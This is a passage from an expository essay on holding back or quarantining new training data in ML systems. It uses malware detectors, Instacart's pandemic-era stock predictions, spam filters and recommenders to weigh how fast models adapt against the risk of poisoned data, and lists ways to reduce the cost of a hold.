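More is known about the effect of having too few labels, which also happens when a quarantine has too few reviewers. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) trained an existing malware detector with only part of its data labelled. Its score, averaged over later months, fell from 0.795 to 0.613 on Windows programs and from 0.879 to 0.780 on Android apps. Their own method, SEED, reached 0.810 and 0.855 with labels for a fifth of its initial training data. How much a label shortage lowers the score therefore depends a lot on the training method.

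*ADAPT* (2025) avoids the wait for labels by training a malware detector on its own predictions. This can work when malware changes gradually, because the old model is still right about most new samples. But if an attacker has already fooled the model, training on its predictions will reinforce the mistake. Amalapuram and colleagues warn that models that label their own data can poison themselves.

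### The pandemic as a false alarm

In March 2020, the coronavirus pandemic changed people's buying habits within days. The new data were accurate and models needed to learn from them, so the episode is a good test of how a quarantine handles a sudden but genuine shift.

Instacart's shoppers collect customers' online grocery orders from ordinary shops. A model predicts which items will be on the shelves, partly from shoppers' records of what they found. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the company's metric for found items fell from 93 to 61 percent and was back to about 85 percent by June. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* reports a similar drop, of nearly 30 percent, in ordered items found.

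The stale model probably caused only part of that fall. When shelves empty within hours, shoppers will fail to find some items however good the predictions are. Restocking must also explain some of the recovery.

Instacart responded by shortening the model's training window. By its own account, the window went from 30 days to a week, and sometimes to three days, while Vanian reports a change from several weeks to at most ten days. The company also began running the model every hour. This is the reverse of a quarantine, because Instacart kept the newest data and dropped the older data. The drift detector ADWIN similarly drops older data from its window after a change.

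Suppose Instacart had instead held all new records for a week. The table shows how many days after a sudden change the model would first train only on post-change records, assuming the same number of records each day.

| Training window | No hold | One-week hold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 | 37 |
| 7 days | 7 | 14 |
| 3 days | 3 | 10 |

The one-week hold adds little to the wait with the old 30-day window, but it more than triples the wait with the three-day window. The shortages also kept changing, with hand sanitizer running out one week and flour the next. A model with a three-day window and a one-week hold would still be training on data from the hand sanitizer shortage when flour ran out.

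A triggered hold would have done little harm before March. In March the alarm would have correctly gone off, and the hold would have kept back the records the model needed. If the operator had waited for the metric to return to normal before releasing data, the hold would still have been in force in June. By then, protests over the killing of George Floyd were changing shopping patterns again, which might have started another hold.

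Reviewers would have had an unusually easy job, though, because shoppers in thousands of shops were reporting the same empty shelves, retailers could confirm them, and the reason was on the news. A triggered hold of a few hours, with a quick check across shops, would have done little harm, while a fixed hold of several weeks would have been disastrous.

Other companies had similar trouble. The consulting firm Pactera Edge said that bulk orders broke one client's inventory predictions and that gloomy news distorted another's analysis of public opinion. Instacart's case is unusual because figures from before and after the shift are public.

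### Who bears the cost

A quarantine that looks for unfamiliar data will mostly hold records about new customers, new products, unusual ways of writing and sudden events. Holding these records back can make a model much less accurate on such cases while barely changing its overall error rate. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 5 percent of mail, and new senders send 2 percent of it. If a hold raises the error rate for new senders from 5 to 30 percent, the overall rate rises only to 5.5 percent. If the provider also leaves the held data out of its test set, the measured error rate may not rise at all.

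No published experiment seems to have measured how quarantining training data affects new users or speakers of a dialect, but evidence from other kinds of delay suggests that concern about these groups is justified. In Wang and Feizi's headline test, adding older training data barely changed overall accuracy but more than halved accuracy on world news. A long hold that made the power company's device C nearly useless would have barely affected device A.

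Recommenders already delay fully adding some new users and items. *TubiFM* retrains daily, but new titles can use placeholders until they get their own identifiers in a refresh about once a month. Monolith, described by Liu and colleagues, leaves out users and videos that have appeared only a few times, because they hardly affect overall quality. It also saves a full backup only once a day, so Liu and colleagues calculate that machine failures would lose a day's feedback from 15,000 of 15 million users every ten days. They call this loss acceptable, and it is for average quality, but they don't report what happened to those 15,000 users' recommendations.

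Partial updates can have the same bias. Yu and colleagues describe systems that save time by sending only the largest changes in a model's parameters to the servers that handle users' requests. This can leave out small but important changes, such as those from an emerging trend.

Newcomers are also the quickest to leave. Instacart found that customers who received everything they ordered were twice as likely to order again as those with many missing items, and the effect was stronger for new customers. If a hold makes a service worse for newcomers and they leave, the model will have even less data about people like them.

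### Ways to reduce the cost

The most direct remedy is to quarantine only the data from suspect sources. If Instacart had distrusted one group of shoppers, it could have held their records and learned about the same shelves from everyone else. This works when several independent sources cover the same thing, but it doesn't help the village sports club whose members are the only people reporting that its mail isn't spam.

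An operator can also delay updates to only part of the model. Monolith updates its entries for particular users and items every minute or so, but updates the weights that all predictions share only once a day. Liu and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss of performance from this. The daily schedule leaves time to check new data before it changes the shared weights. But it gives little protection against fake clicks on a video, because the video's own entry is not delayed and affects predictions for everyone who might see it.

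For the email provider, the individual mailbox is a better dividing line. A "not spam" report could change how the filter treats that sender's mail immediately for the person who filed it, and after a week for everyone else. Customers who mark one receipt as "not spam" would get the next one in their inbox. The spammer would gain nothing from the immediate change, which would only send more of his spam to his own accounts. But customers who never look in their junk folder would still have to wait.

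Held data can still strongly influence training when it is given a low weight. On the day of the surge, the provider had about 10,000 ordinary reports and 50,000 extra ones. If it could tell them apart and gave each extra report a tenth of the normal weight, the extra reports would still make up a third of the training signal. Reducing their share to 5 percent would require a weight of about 0.01, which is almost a full hold. If the extra reports turned out to be honest, the low weight would slow learning just as much. Hu and Duan's impossibility result describes the same dilemma.

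SEED uses a more limited hold for labels that may be wrong. It keeps new samples out of its rehearsal store of old examples for a fixed period while their labels settle. A wrong label can still affect the model when it first arrives, but the model doesn't keep rehearsing it.

Another option is a separate model for the held data. Yu and colleagues train small add-ons, called adapters, on recent activity and combine them with the main model's tables. The adapters need less than 2 percent as much memory as the tables. They do this for speed, but an operator could also train an adapter on held data, compare its answers with the main model's, and use it only where being out of date does the most harm. If reviewers reject the data, the operator can delete the adapter without rolling back the main model. The operator would also need to remove any clicks or reports that the adapter had already influenced.

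Held inputs can be useful even when nobody trusts their labels. Csaba and colleagues tried 12 existing methods of learning from new pictures without labels, and none beat waiting for the labels and training on them. Their own method uses the new pictures to choose which old, labelled ones to train on again. On landmarks, it recovered all the accuracy lost to a ten-batch delay and 87 percent of the loss at 100 batches. On photo locations, it recovered between 16 and 33 percent. On the yearbook portraits, it recovered almost nothing, which Csaba and colleagues attribute partly to the task being hard without earlier knowledge of fashion. The method therefore suits the return of something familiar, such as a sale season, better than something new, such as the pandemic. A false label in quarantine can't reach the model this way, though an attacker could still influence which old examples the model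 trains on again.

Hand-written rules are the fastest way to cover urgent cases. Instacart's models need many observations before they adapt, so the company lets customers order an item only if its predicted chance of being in stock meets an adjustable threshold. Suppose the threshold for eggs is 60 percent, and the model still predicts a 70 percent chance that they are in stock when the true chance has fallen to 40 percent. Raising the threshold to 80 percent stops customers from ordering eggs that probably aren't there, without retraining the model. It also hides eggs from customers of shops that still have them, so Instacart can vary the threshold by retailer, place and type of product.

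The email provider could similarly write a rule that accepts the shop's new receipts if they carry its verified digital signature, and keep the reports in quarantine. Such a rule helps only senders that the provider's staff know about. It should also have an expiry date, or it will eventually be as out of date as the model.
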